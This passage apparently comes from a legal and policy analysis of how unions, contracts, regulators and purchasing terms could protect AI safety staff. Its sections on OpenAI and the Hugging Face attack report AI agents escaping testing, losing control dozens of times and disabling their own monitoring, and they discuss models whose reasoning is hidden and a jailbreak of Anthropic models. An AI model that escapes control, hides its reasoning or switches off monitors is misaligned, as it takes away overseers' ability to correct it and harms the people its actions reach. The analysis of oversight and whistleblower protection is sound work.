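The unions want Google to stop supplying AI to the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military. This demand has the least legal support, because Google wouldn't have to bargain over it and a strike over it would probably fall outside the definition of a trade dispute.

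A voluntary agreement could be enforced only if it were made legally binding in writing and signed by the right company. The unions made their request to Google UK, but another Google company may hold the contracts with the Pentagon or Israel. If only Google UK made the promise, an English court couldn't easily stop an American company from continuing the work. A judge might also hesitate to order Google to break a contract with a foreign government. The realistic option is to press Google before such a contract comes up for renewal.

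#### Restoring the weapons pledge

The unions also want Google to restore its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance. Google could delete the pledge again if it only put it back on its website. Individual staff would struggle to enforce it even if it were in a collective agreement, because it describes what the company builds and not what an employee has to do.

A narrower promise would be easier to enforce. Google could sign a legally binding agreement to give the unions 90 days' notice before it changes its AI principles and to publish its reasons. Anyone could tell whether it had done so, and a court could order it to wait. Under such an agreement, staff would have had three months to object or leave before Google changed the principles in February 2025. The agreement would delay a change but couldn't prevent it.

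#### An independent ethics body

DeepMind has already had an ethics board, which met once, so the terms of a new one would matter more than the decision to create it. A useful agreement might require the board to meet every three months, let staff elect some of its members, and give it ten working days to review any military contract before Google signs. If the agreement were legally binding, the unions could enforce these duties, because missed meetings and deadlines are easy to prove.

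The body's limited access to information is a more serious problem. Members without security clearance couldn't see the details of classified work, and Andreas Kirsch, the scientist who resigned in October, said that even Google could see little of what the Pentagon did with its models. The body might be able to review a contract's terms but never find out whether the customer had kept to them. Google would probably also refuse to give it a veto.

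#### A right to refuse

The individual right to refuse work on moral grounds is the demand most likely to become enforceable. It concerns each employee's own duties, so it suits an individual contract. It also gives the unions their best chance of a lawful strike. Google doesn't have to bargain over it, but may find it easier to grant this right than to give up a military contract. British law already gives shop workers a similar right to opt out of Sunday work, and employers may not dismiss them for doing so.

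A clause might read:

> An employee may decline in writing to do any task for a customer or purpose listed in Schedule 1. The Company will then give her other work at the same grade and pay within ten working days. It will not hold the refusal against her in any decision about pay, promotion or dismissal. This clause is part of each employee's contract.

The employee could refuse the task without first getting a court order, because her manager would have no right to give it to her. This protection would take effect immediately, which is rare among those available to safety staff. If Google dismissed her for refusing, she could claim unfair dismissal. Schedule 1 could also list safety matters, such as switching off a monitoring system before anyone has reviewed the decision.

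Some staff may have a weaker version of this right already. The Equality Act 2010 protects serious philosophical beliefs, which can include pacifism, so a pacifist could argue that an order to work on weapons discriminates against her. But an employer can often justify such an order with a good business reason, and someone who objects only to one government's conduct may not qualify.

A right to refuse is weak because most of the work behind a military system isn't specifically military. An engineer who makes Gemini better at reading images improves it for both hospitals and the Pentagon. If the clause covers only projects for a military customer, she still has to improve a model that the military uses. If it covers all work on Gemini, hundreds of people could refuse to work on the company's main product on full pay, and Google would be very unlikely to sign it.

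## Orders, audits and purchasing conditions from public bodies

A public body can act against a company without waiting for staff to organise or an employee to bring a claim. It can issue an order under a statute, or attach conditions to something the company wants, such as approval for a restructuring or a government contract. Most of the orders and conditions AI developers have faced so far concern their models or boards, and few mention the people who do safety work.

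### The attorneys general's terms for OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise what happens to a charity's assets. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. It had to accept a list of terms before the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, agreed not to object.

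California's terms are in a memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI. The conditions in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) are much the same. Several of them concern OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. Its chair, initially Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings.
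- It oversees the safety of model development and deployment. It can demand safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- In California, the nonprofit and the company must also sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. OpenAI must warn Bonta before it materially changes the committee's authority.

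Neither California's memorandum nor the conditions Delaware announced set a minimum number of safety staff, give them a budget or protect them from dismissal. Four months later, OpenAI closed its six-person Mission Alignment group, apparently without breaking any of these terms.

The nearest thing to a staffing rule is a clause requiring the company to lend the nonprofit, free of charge, the employees and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could therefore ask for 20 evaluators to work for the safety committee. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of advocates who had opposed the original plan, recommends full-time staff for the committee because part-time directors can't supervise a company with thousands of employees.

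But at the time of the restructuring, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of the company, so the people requesting the evaluators would be almost the same as the people required to release them. Delaware required the nonprofit to have a second director from outside the company's board within a year. Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

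#### Who can enforce the terms

Bonta can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Jennings represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". An evaluator isn't a party to either agreement, so if the committee ignores her warning, she probably can't sue and can only ask an attorney general to act.

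The attorneys general would have to find the breach first. Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and his lawyers could ask at these meetings how many people do safety work. He can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review major transactions, such as a change of control. The committee's powers depend partly on a September 2024 document that OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain assessed the deal. Unless outsiders can read it, it will be hard to prove that the committee neglected its duties.

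In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit the deal, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). They argued that a trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman had produced new evidence that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under consumer-protection and public-nuisance law. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

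OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, he also wants penalties and an order to test and develop models safely. Monitoring depends partly on staffing, so an order could include a condition like the one for the monitoring desk, under which agents lose internet access whenever nobody is watching them. Regulators have already tied a bank's growth to its internal controls. In 2018 the US Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size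 at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and risk management, and kept the limit in place until 2025.

The investigation also gives staff a reason to come forward. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. An employee who knows which incident logs exist could tell his lawyers what to ask for. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that his office invites anyone with relevant information to contact it. SB 53 protects the staff it covers when they report the dangers it covers to the attorney general.

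In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a motion to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Such an order would give outsiders control over models, but it wouldn't protect an employee who warned those outsiders about a model.

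### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission doesn't need to sue first. Since 2 August 2026, Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act have allowed it to take these steps against providers of general-purpose models:

- demand documents and information;
- test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary;
- require a company to comply with the Act or reduce a serious systemic risk;
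- restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

It can fine a company that refuses. The company can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

Parliament and the member states wrote these powers mainly for models, but the Commission could also use them to check whether signatories to the Code of Practice have provided the staffing they promised.

Under Article 93, the Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider of a model that poses systemic risk. If the provider offers to reduce the risk in a particular way, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. For example, a developer that wanted to avoid a recall might offer to staff its monitoring desk around the clock. Making that offer binding would set a minimum staffing level for that company, which the Commission could enforce. But the Commission couldn't use these articles to give a dismissed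 evaluator her job back, so she would have to claim under her country's whistleblower law.

### What an FTC consent order could contain

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026. The inquiry doesn't seem to have produced charges yet. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, for example if a company claims to monitor its AI agents constantly but has nobody doing so at night. It has no general power to set staffing levels or protect whistleblowers.

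The FTC often settles cases through consent orders, in which a company can accept terms that no statute would have imposed. When Facebook settled a privacy case in 2019, it paid $5 billion and agreed to appoint compliance officers who could be removed only by an independent committee of its board, not by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. A similar term would protect a developer's head of evaluations from dismissal by executives whose releases she might delay.

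An order can also help staff resist an instruction. Twitter was under an FTC order on data security when Elon Musk bought it in 2022 and told employees to give outside writers full access to its systems. According to a 2024 letter from the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, longtime security employees stepped in and limited the access. They had no right to sue under the order, but they could cite it, rather than their own opinions, as a reason to refuse.

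An order's wording has to be precise. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to run a "reasonable" security programme, because the order didn't specify what the laboratory had to do. An order to employ "adequate safety staff" could fail for the same reason. An order to keep one qualified person at each monitoring post would be much more likely to survive a challenge. FTC orders usually last 20 years, and each violation can carry a penalty of a little over $50,000. If a court counted 100 unstaffed shifts as 100 violations, the company could owe about $5 million.

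### The export controls of June 2026

The fastest public order so far applied only to models. As Lau and colleagues recount, Amazon's chief executive reportedly warned the US Treasury secretary in June 2026 about a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) in Anthropic's Fable 5. Dario Amodei refused a request to withdraw Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, because he considered the jailbreak too narrow to justify withdrawal. The Trump administration then imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic could not block only foreign users and foreign employees, so it removed public access to the models worldwide.

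On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls four days later, after Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak. The department reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

Few employment remedies could work so quickly, but the controls didn't require Anthropic to assign anyone to look for further jailbreaks, or to protect an employee who found one. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export, so the controls could even have prevented a safety researcher on a visa from using the model she was testing.

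### Outside review, from voluntary to mandatory

Outside reviewers can look for problems before a public body has to act. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary "statement of principles". According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, one of its four commitments is to work with an external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", so a company that breaks one faces criticism but no legal penalty. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, objects that companies will share what suits them and hide the rest.

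Anthropic has gone further with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware, internal tools and systems, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The evaluators can ask Anthropic's employees for information, except on subjects the company considers too likely to leak, such as model architectures (the models' internal designs).

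OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, assessed its safety systems from inside. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Redactions can protect real secrets, but readers can't tell whether they also hide an embarrassing result. It would help if a third party could check each redaction and publish how many it rejected.

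California's registry of AI auditors gives the state some control over who audits developers, but it doesn't by itself require developers to hire an auditor. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

Even a compulsory audit may not cover staffing. An auditor normally checks a company's conduct against the company's published safety framework, so an understaffed night shift may pass unless the framework sets a minimum number of people.

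Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they audit. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services to it. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors of listed companies from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and created a public body to inspect the auditors. An AI auditor that also sold model testing to the developer it audits would have a similar conflict of interest.

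### Can an outsider replace a protected insider?

An outside evaluator has some advantages over an employee. The developer doesn't decide her bonus or promotion, and her organisation can publish a critical report under its own name. Outsiders have also found problems that OpenAI's monitoring missed. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it, an account Bonta repeats in his complaint.

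But outside evaluators often need an employee to tell them where to look. Suppose 50,000 test records include ten in which an agent switched off its own monitoring. An evaluator who reads 500 records at random has about a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten. If an employee tells her that all of these cases are in one batch of 1,000, and she reads 500 of those at random, her chance rises above 99.9%.

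The METR inquiry into the Hugging Face attack depended on insiders. OpenAI appointed Tomek Korbak, one of its safety researchers, to the team that worked with METR, and he says he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI later dismissed him, but denies that it did so because he raised safety concerns. He says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Whatever the reason for his dismissal, evaluators working on site will learn much less if staff won't speak to them.

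Anthropic's exclusion of architectures also means that METR may not learn that the company is considering a design whose reasoning would be harder to read. METR can test whether a finished model's written reasoning still matches its behaviour, but an employee could object to the design before the company spent months training a model with it.

Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. An access agreement could include one:

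> Any employee may answer an embedded evaluator's question about a subject listed in Schedule 1 without asking a manager. If an employee is unsure whether an answer is allowed, the Company will tell her in writing within one working day. The Company will not discipline her for an answer she reasonably believed Schedule 1 allowed.

The agreement would need to give employees the right to enforce this, or the company would have to copy it into their contracts. Otherwise only the evaluator's organisation could complain of a breach, and it might hesitate to sue a company that can end its access.

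### Whistleblower protection for federal contractors' staff

Governments can also set terms when they buy AI. Two US statutes already forbid federal contractors and subcontractors to punish an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes is evidence of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". 10 U.S.C. 4701 covers work for the Defense Department and NASA, and 41 U.S.C. 4712 covers work for most other federal agencies.

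She may report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, an official who oversees the contract, a law-enforcement agency, or someone at her company whose job includes dealing with misconduct. Neither statute protects a report to the press.

The statutes may cover dangers unrelated to a federal contract or grant. They expressly require that connection for gross mismanagement and breaches of law, but not for dangers. Nor do they require the employee to work on the contract. On a literal reading, a researcher whose employer sells a chatbot to the Pentagon could report that a separate model might escape its test environment. The company would probably argue that Congress meant only dangers connected with the contract, and a court might agree.

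It also matters which company signed. The Pentagon's $200 million award to OpenAI in June 2025 went to a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC. A researcher employed by another OpenAI company might have to show that her employer was a subcontractor. The award was also an "other transaction", a flexible agreement that most procurement rules don't cover, so OpenAI could argue that it wasn't a contract. An employee has a stronger claim if her own employer has signed an ordinary contract. Separate rules apply to much of the work for intelligence agencies.

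An employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general. The agency can order the company to reinstate her with back pay. If the agency refuses, or doesn't decide within 210 days, she can sue. No employment agreement can waive these rights, but in *Robertson v. Intratek* (2020) a federal appeals court held that an employee could still have to arbitrate a section 4712 claim.

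The contractor statutes could help the San Francisco evaluator who expected an escaped agent to injure a few people. SB 53 didn't protect her because the harm she expected was too small, but the contractor statutes don't require a minimum level of harm. If her employer had a covered contract, she could write to the inspector general.

### Staffing terms in government contracts

Governments have long used their purchases to set labour terms. Since 1931 the US Davis-Bacon Act has required contractors on most federal construction projects to pay at least the local prevailing wage. Many federal service contracts also have a "key personnel" clause that stops the contractor from replacing named people without first telling the agency or getting its consent.

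An agency that buys an AI model could combine such a clause with a staffing minimum:

> While the Agency uses the Model, the Contractor will keep a qualified person at each monitoring post listed in Schedule 1. It will give the Agency 30 days' notice, with reasons, before it removes its head of evaluations. If a post is empty for more than 15 minutes, the Contractor will suspend the Model's access to the Agency's systems until someone fills the post. The Agency may withhold 5% of the monthly fee for each week in which the Contractor breaks this clause.

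The agency should get notice of a dismissal but have no power to veto it. An official who could choose the head of evaluations might use that power to replace a head who objected to a military project.

American states have less freedom than the federal government to use purchasing this way, because federal labour law limits what they can regulate. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from boycotting companies that had repeatedly broken that law, because the boycott was a punishment. In the *Boston Harbor* case (1993), it let a Massachusetts agency require builders on a harbour clean-up to accept a union agreement, because the agency was acting like a private customer that wanted the work done on time. California could therefore probably require a developer to provide staff to monitor a system the state buys, but it would have more trouble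 refusing to buy from every developer that had dismissed union organisers.

Purchasing conditions can also weaken safety terms. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that requires military and intelligence agencies to end contracts with vendors that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools. Lau and colleagues report that observers widely read it as aimed at Anthropic. A developer that wants to stay on the Pentagon's list may avoid promising its staff anything that could look like such a limit. An individual right to refuse military work shouldn't count as one if the company gives the task to someone else.

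A purchaser's influence over a company depends on how much the company needs the purchaser's money. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $200 million contract is 1% of a year's revenue. The developer might accept a small monitoring team to keep that contract, but it would be unlikely to delay its main product for a month.

### Political pressure, weak expertise and orders that lapse

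Officials who can bind one company at a time can favour friends and punish critics. Representative Lori Trahan complained in June that Trump appointees were deciding "company by company" who got access to new models. Dean Ball, who wrote much of the administration's 2025 AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, said the government's approval requirements kept changing and were always secret. The best safeguard is to make officials publish their terms and reasons and let the company appeal. Bonta's memorandum with OpenAI meets part of that standard, because anyone can read it and a court can settle disputes about it.

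Officials may also ask for the wrong thing because they don't understand the technology. White House officials first told WIRED magazine that Anthropic could release its models again only if it guaranteed that nobody could get round the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts thought this might be impossible. Staffing conditions require less technical knowledge. An inspector who can't explain how a jailbreak works can still see whether anyone is at the monitoring desk, though she would need expert help to decide whether that person is qualified.

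Public terms can also be revoked or go unenforced when a new official takes office. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson issued an order that barred federal contractors from discriminating against workers, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Voters elect the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and a successor could choose not to enforce the OpenAI terms.

A public body can help keep a staff protection in place after an order is cancelled by requiring the company to write it into employees' contracts. An agency could, for instance, buy a model only if the developer gives each evaluator a contractual right to report a failed test to the board and get a written answer before release. If the evaluator's contract said that this right would outlast the purchase, a later administration could cancel the order, but the evaluator would keep the right unless she agreed to give it up.

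## Three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI, and how the protections apply

None of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 is known to have had a contractual right of that kind. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang would have to rely mainly on statutes, which forbid only certain reasons for dismissal. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why they were dismissed, and most of the evidence is private. The public facts don't settle who is right, but they show what each side would have to prove.

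### The leak investigation

Korbak and Balesni studied how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In August, according to The Wall Street Journal, Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose designs hide their reasoning. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and he also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Korbak was in touch with Greenblatt too, because METR had hired Greenblatt to help examine the logs of the Hugging Face attack. They communicated through OpenAI's internal Slack and the encrypted messaging app Signal.

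On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", but within weeks the company was looking for a leaker. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators saw that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

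The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, but the news broke that day, so the meetings may have taken place slightly earlier. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and the three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

The request to see the phones was probably lawful if the researchers worked in California. The state generally bars employers from asking for access to employees' personal accounts and messages, but they may ask for material they reasonably believe is relevant to a misconduct investigation. They may use that material only for the investigation or a related proceeding.

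### The reasons each side gives

The three say OpenAI gave them different reasons, and none in writing.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him which messages were wrong |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
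| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked |

Wang says the two inboxes appeared as one on her phone. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and, by her account, told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI first said that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". In its reply of 9 October, which Financial Express reproduces, the company said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It added that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. But it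 did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the researchers had broken, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*.

A spokeswoman later told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thought Wang did wrong. The company may have objected to how she used the access.

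OpenAI may have good reasons to say so little. A detailed accusation could reveal the secret it was trying to protect, and the researchers could sue for defamation if the accusation were false. The lack of detail therefore doesn't show that OpenAI has no evidence.

### The letters and the lack of a legal claim

Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their case on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. They write that the company was still developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that they followed the norms of the time. They also mention a rumour about a shared "board-level memo" and say nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

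They asked OpenAI to embed outside auditors as it had promised, to preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. But in November all three criticised the company's new agreements with four outside assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they saw these as a retreat from Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access.

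On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Altman a letter with 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal, according to Constantin (2026) in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The deadline was 13 November, but no reply seems to be public. OpenAI doesn't have to answer, because the letter is not a subpoena.

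As of December 2026, there is no public sign that the researchers have filed a charge or a lawsuit, or reached a settlement. California's suit of 16 November, which The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) describes, is about the Hugging Face attack and isn't a claim on their behalf. The researchers can still file a charge at the National Labor Relations Board until about the end of March 2027, and California usually allows three years for a lawsuit under its general whistleblower law. If their contracts require arbitration, a claim might never become public.

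### Would SB 53 protect them?

California's SB 53 mainly protects staff who work on critical safety risks, a group that Winshell (2025) says was narrowed by late amendments, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. If all three researchers worked in California, they would probably qualify even on a narrow reading, because Korbak and Balesni looked for signs that models were escaping human control, and Wang worked on the arguments for whether models were safe.

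A bigger problem is that SB 53 covers reports to certain managers, colleagues and officials, but not to METR, Redwood Research or Greenblatt. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak only because of his messages to METR, as he says it told him, the dismissal probably didn't break SB 53, even if the messages were part of his job.

The researchers would have to show that raising concerns inside the company contributed to their dismissals. Korbak says he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni discussed the proposal with senior people, who may have included a manager with authority over him. The public accounts don't clearly show that Wang made a similar report to a manager. Her best-known statement is the Pacing the Frontier letter, which she signed and which was about the whole industry. The October letter to OpenAI's committees can't help any of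 them, because they wrote it after the dismissals.

What they wrote matters as well. Compare two messages to a manager:

- "The industry should agree not to build models whose reasoning we can't read."
- "In our tests, this model hid its plans in a third of the runs. If we give it internet access next month, it could disable hospitals before we notice."

The first recommends a policy and would probably not count as a report of a specific and substantial danger. The second might count if the employee reasonably believed that more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured. She could also report a breach of SB 53 if OpenAI had promised in its published safety framework to monitor the model's reasoning and could no longer do so.

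The House Democrats' letter describes warnings that are closer to the second message. Citing The New York Times, it says that two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

### Was the work on monitorability concerted activity?

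Balesni wrote the August proposal with colleagues, so the work was concerted in the ordinary sense. But a rule against unreadable models mainly protects the public, so section 7 barely covers it, if at all. OpenAI could also argue that Balesni worked on the standard as part of his job, rather than joining colleagues to press their employer. The Board would probably reject a claim based on the proposal alone. Wang faces a further difficulty because OpenAI might argue that co-leading a programme made her a supervisor.

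The request for clear rules on outside contacts is much closer to an ordinary labour demand. If staff can lose their jobs for a message to an evaluator, the rule about such messages is a working condition. If ten current employees wrote to OpenAI to ask for that rule in writing, or to protest against the dismissals because they feared for their own jobs, Section 7 would very probably protect those who aren't supervisors or managers. That would be better protection than the three researchers had when they defended monitorability.

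### Would the federal bill change the result?

Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help Korbak and Balesni mainly with the content of their reports. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so they could rely on a reasonable belief that there was a substantial and specific danger. They would also have to show that OpenAI had failed to respond appropriately. OpenAI could argue that its published research on monitorability showed it was already responding.

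The bill still wouldn't directly protect messages to METR or Greenblatt, because it doesn't list private evaluators as recipients. It also probably wouldn't help these three researchers, because courts usually don't apply new employment rights to earlier dismissals unless Congress clearly says so.

### Proof when the two sides give different motives

OpenAI might have been annoyed by Korbak's warnings and also have believed that he broke its rules on Signal. US law deals with such mixed motives in two steps. The employee first has to connect the protected activity to the dismissal, and the employer can then try to prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

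The second step is harder for the employer under SB 53 than under federal labour law. Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that an employee's report contributed to his dismissal, and 65% likely that the company would have dismissed him anyway. Courts don't put a number on "clear and convincing" evidence, so the table's threshold of about 75% is an assumption.

| Law | Employee must show | Employer must show | Result |
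|---|---|---|---|
| National Labor Relations Act, under *Wright Line* (1980) | Protected activity was a motivating factor: over 50% | Same decision anyway: over 50% | Employer wins |
| SB 53 and Grassley's bill | The report was a contributing factor: over 50% | Same decision anyway: about 75% | Employee wins |

Under both SB 53 and the bill, a whistleblower's report doesn't have to be the main reason for the dismissal. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court considered the airline-law rule that the bill adopts and held that a whistleblower must prove the report contributed to the employer's decision, but not that the employer meant to retaliate.

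The researchers would probably start with the way OpenAI dismissed them. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that three weak and different reasons for three simultaneous dismissals suggest a pretext. Courts do treat changing explanations as evidence of pretext, and OpenAI's public account has moved from mishandled information to a wider breach of trust, and later to a "pattern of misconduct", quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. But the statements could also describe the same facts in a little more detail each time. Investigators looking for one leak may also find three separate breaches, and a company may hold the dismissal meetings at the same time so that nobody can warn the others.

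OpenAI could reply that the leak, not the researchers' views, prompted the investigation. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, so Wang's signature doesn't explain why the company picked her. Pachocki has publicly expressed the same worry about monitorability. thezvi recalls that Korbak had posted that he was "very happy" to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of OpenAI's work. OpenAI could also have had a legal reason to object to disappearing messages, though it doesn't seem to have given one. A company that expects a lawsuit must keep relevant messages, and OpenAI could expect one after its agents had attacked another company.

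The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other staff for similar conduct. If an engineer with no record of raising concerns used disappearing messages with an outside contractor and received only a warning, OpenAI would struggle to prove that it would have dismissed Korbak anyway. If it had dismissed such an engineer, its defence would be strong. The researchers could demand records of such cases in a lawsuit. OpenAI might try to withhold its investigation report as legal advice, but it would have trouble doing so if it also relied on the report in its defence.

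OpenAI couldn't use misconduct it discovered after the dismissals as the reason for them. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), an age-discrimination case, an employer learned during the lawsuit that the employee had copied confidential papers. The Supreme Court let her claim continue, but held that employees in her position generally can't get their jobs back or claim pay lost after the discovery.

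An honest mistake would be a defence too. Balesni said part of him wished the cause was just "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". If that was the cause, the dismissal would probably be lawful, because an at-will employer may dismiss someone for a mistaken reason as long as it isn't one the law forbids.

### What a just-cause clause would have required

Most American union contracts forbid dismissal without "just cause". The employer has to prove its reason to an arbitrator, so an employee can win without showing that the company meant to punish her for speaking up. The New York Times Tech Guild won this protection in its first contract, in December 2024.

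Arbitrators often use seven questions from *Enterprise Wire* (1966). They would test both sides' accounts.

| Arbitrator's question | How it applies to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Did the employee know the rule and the penalty? | OpenAI calls its policies clear; the researchers say some were still being developed |
| Was the rule reasonable? | A ban on unapproved apps for confidential work probably is |
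| Did the employer investigate first? | Yes, for at least a week |
| Was the investigation fair? | The researchers say they couldn't answer allegations that nobody put to them |
| Was there substantial evidence? | OpenAI has published none |
| Did it treat others alike? | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley |
| Did the penalty fit the offence? | Wang says that she reported her mistake at once; OpenAI says it forgives good-faith mistakes |

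A contract can require the company to give its reasons and evidence for a dismissal in writing, for example within two days. The arbitrator could examine confidential model designs in private. If OpenAI proved only that Korbak had used an unapproved app, the arbitrator might replace the dismissal with a warning and award him his lost pay. If it proved that he had leaked the design of Astra, she would almost certainly uphold the dismissal.

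A recognised union would also have changed the first meeting. Under *NLRB v. Weingarten* (1975), an employee represented by a union may ask for a union representative at an interview that she reasonably believes could lead to discipline. A representative could have asked what the investigators suspected before anyone unlocked a phone. The Labor Board doesn't currently extend this right to workplaces without a union.

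Arbitration can take many months, and a safety researcher loses touch with her models in the meantime. Some steelworkers' contracts deal with this delay by keeping many dismissed employees at work until the arbitrator rules. OpenAI couldn't reasonably leave a suspected leaker with access to its secrets, but it could suspend her on full pay. If each of the three researchers earned $50,000 a month and the case took four months, this would cost OpenAI a modest $600,000. OpenAI would also no longer gain from delay.

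The clause would protect only people in the bargaining unit, so it might not cover Wang if she counted as a supervisor. An evaluator could also negotiate just-cause protection in her own contract, without a union.

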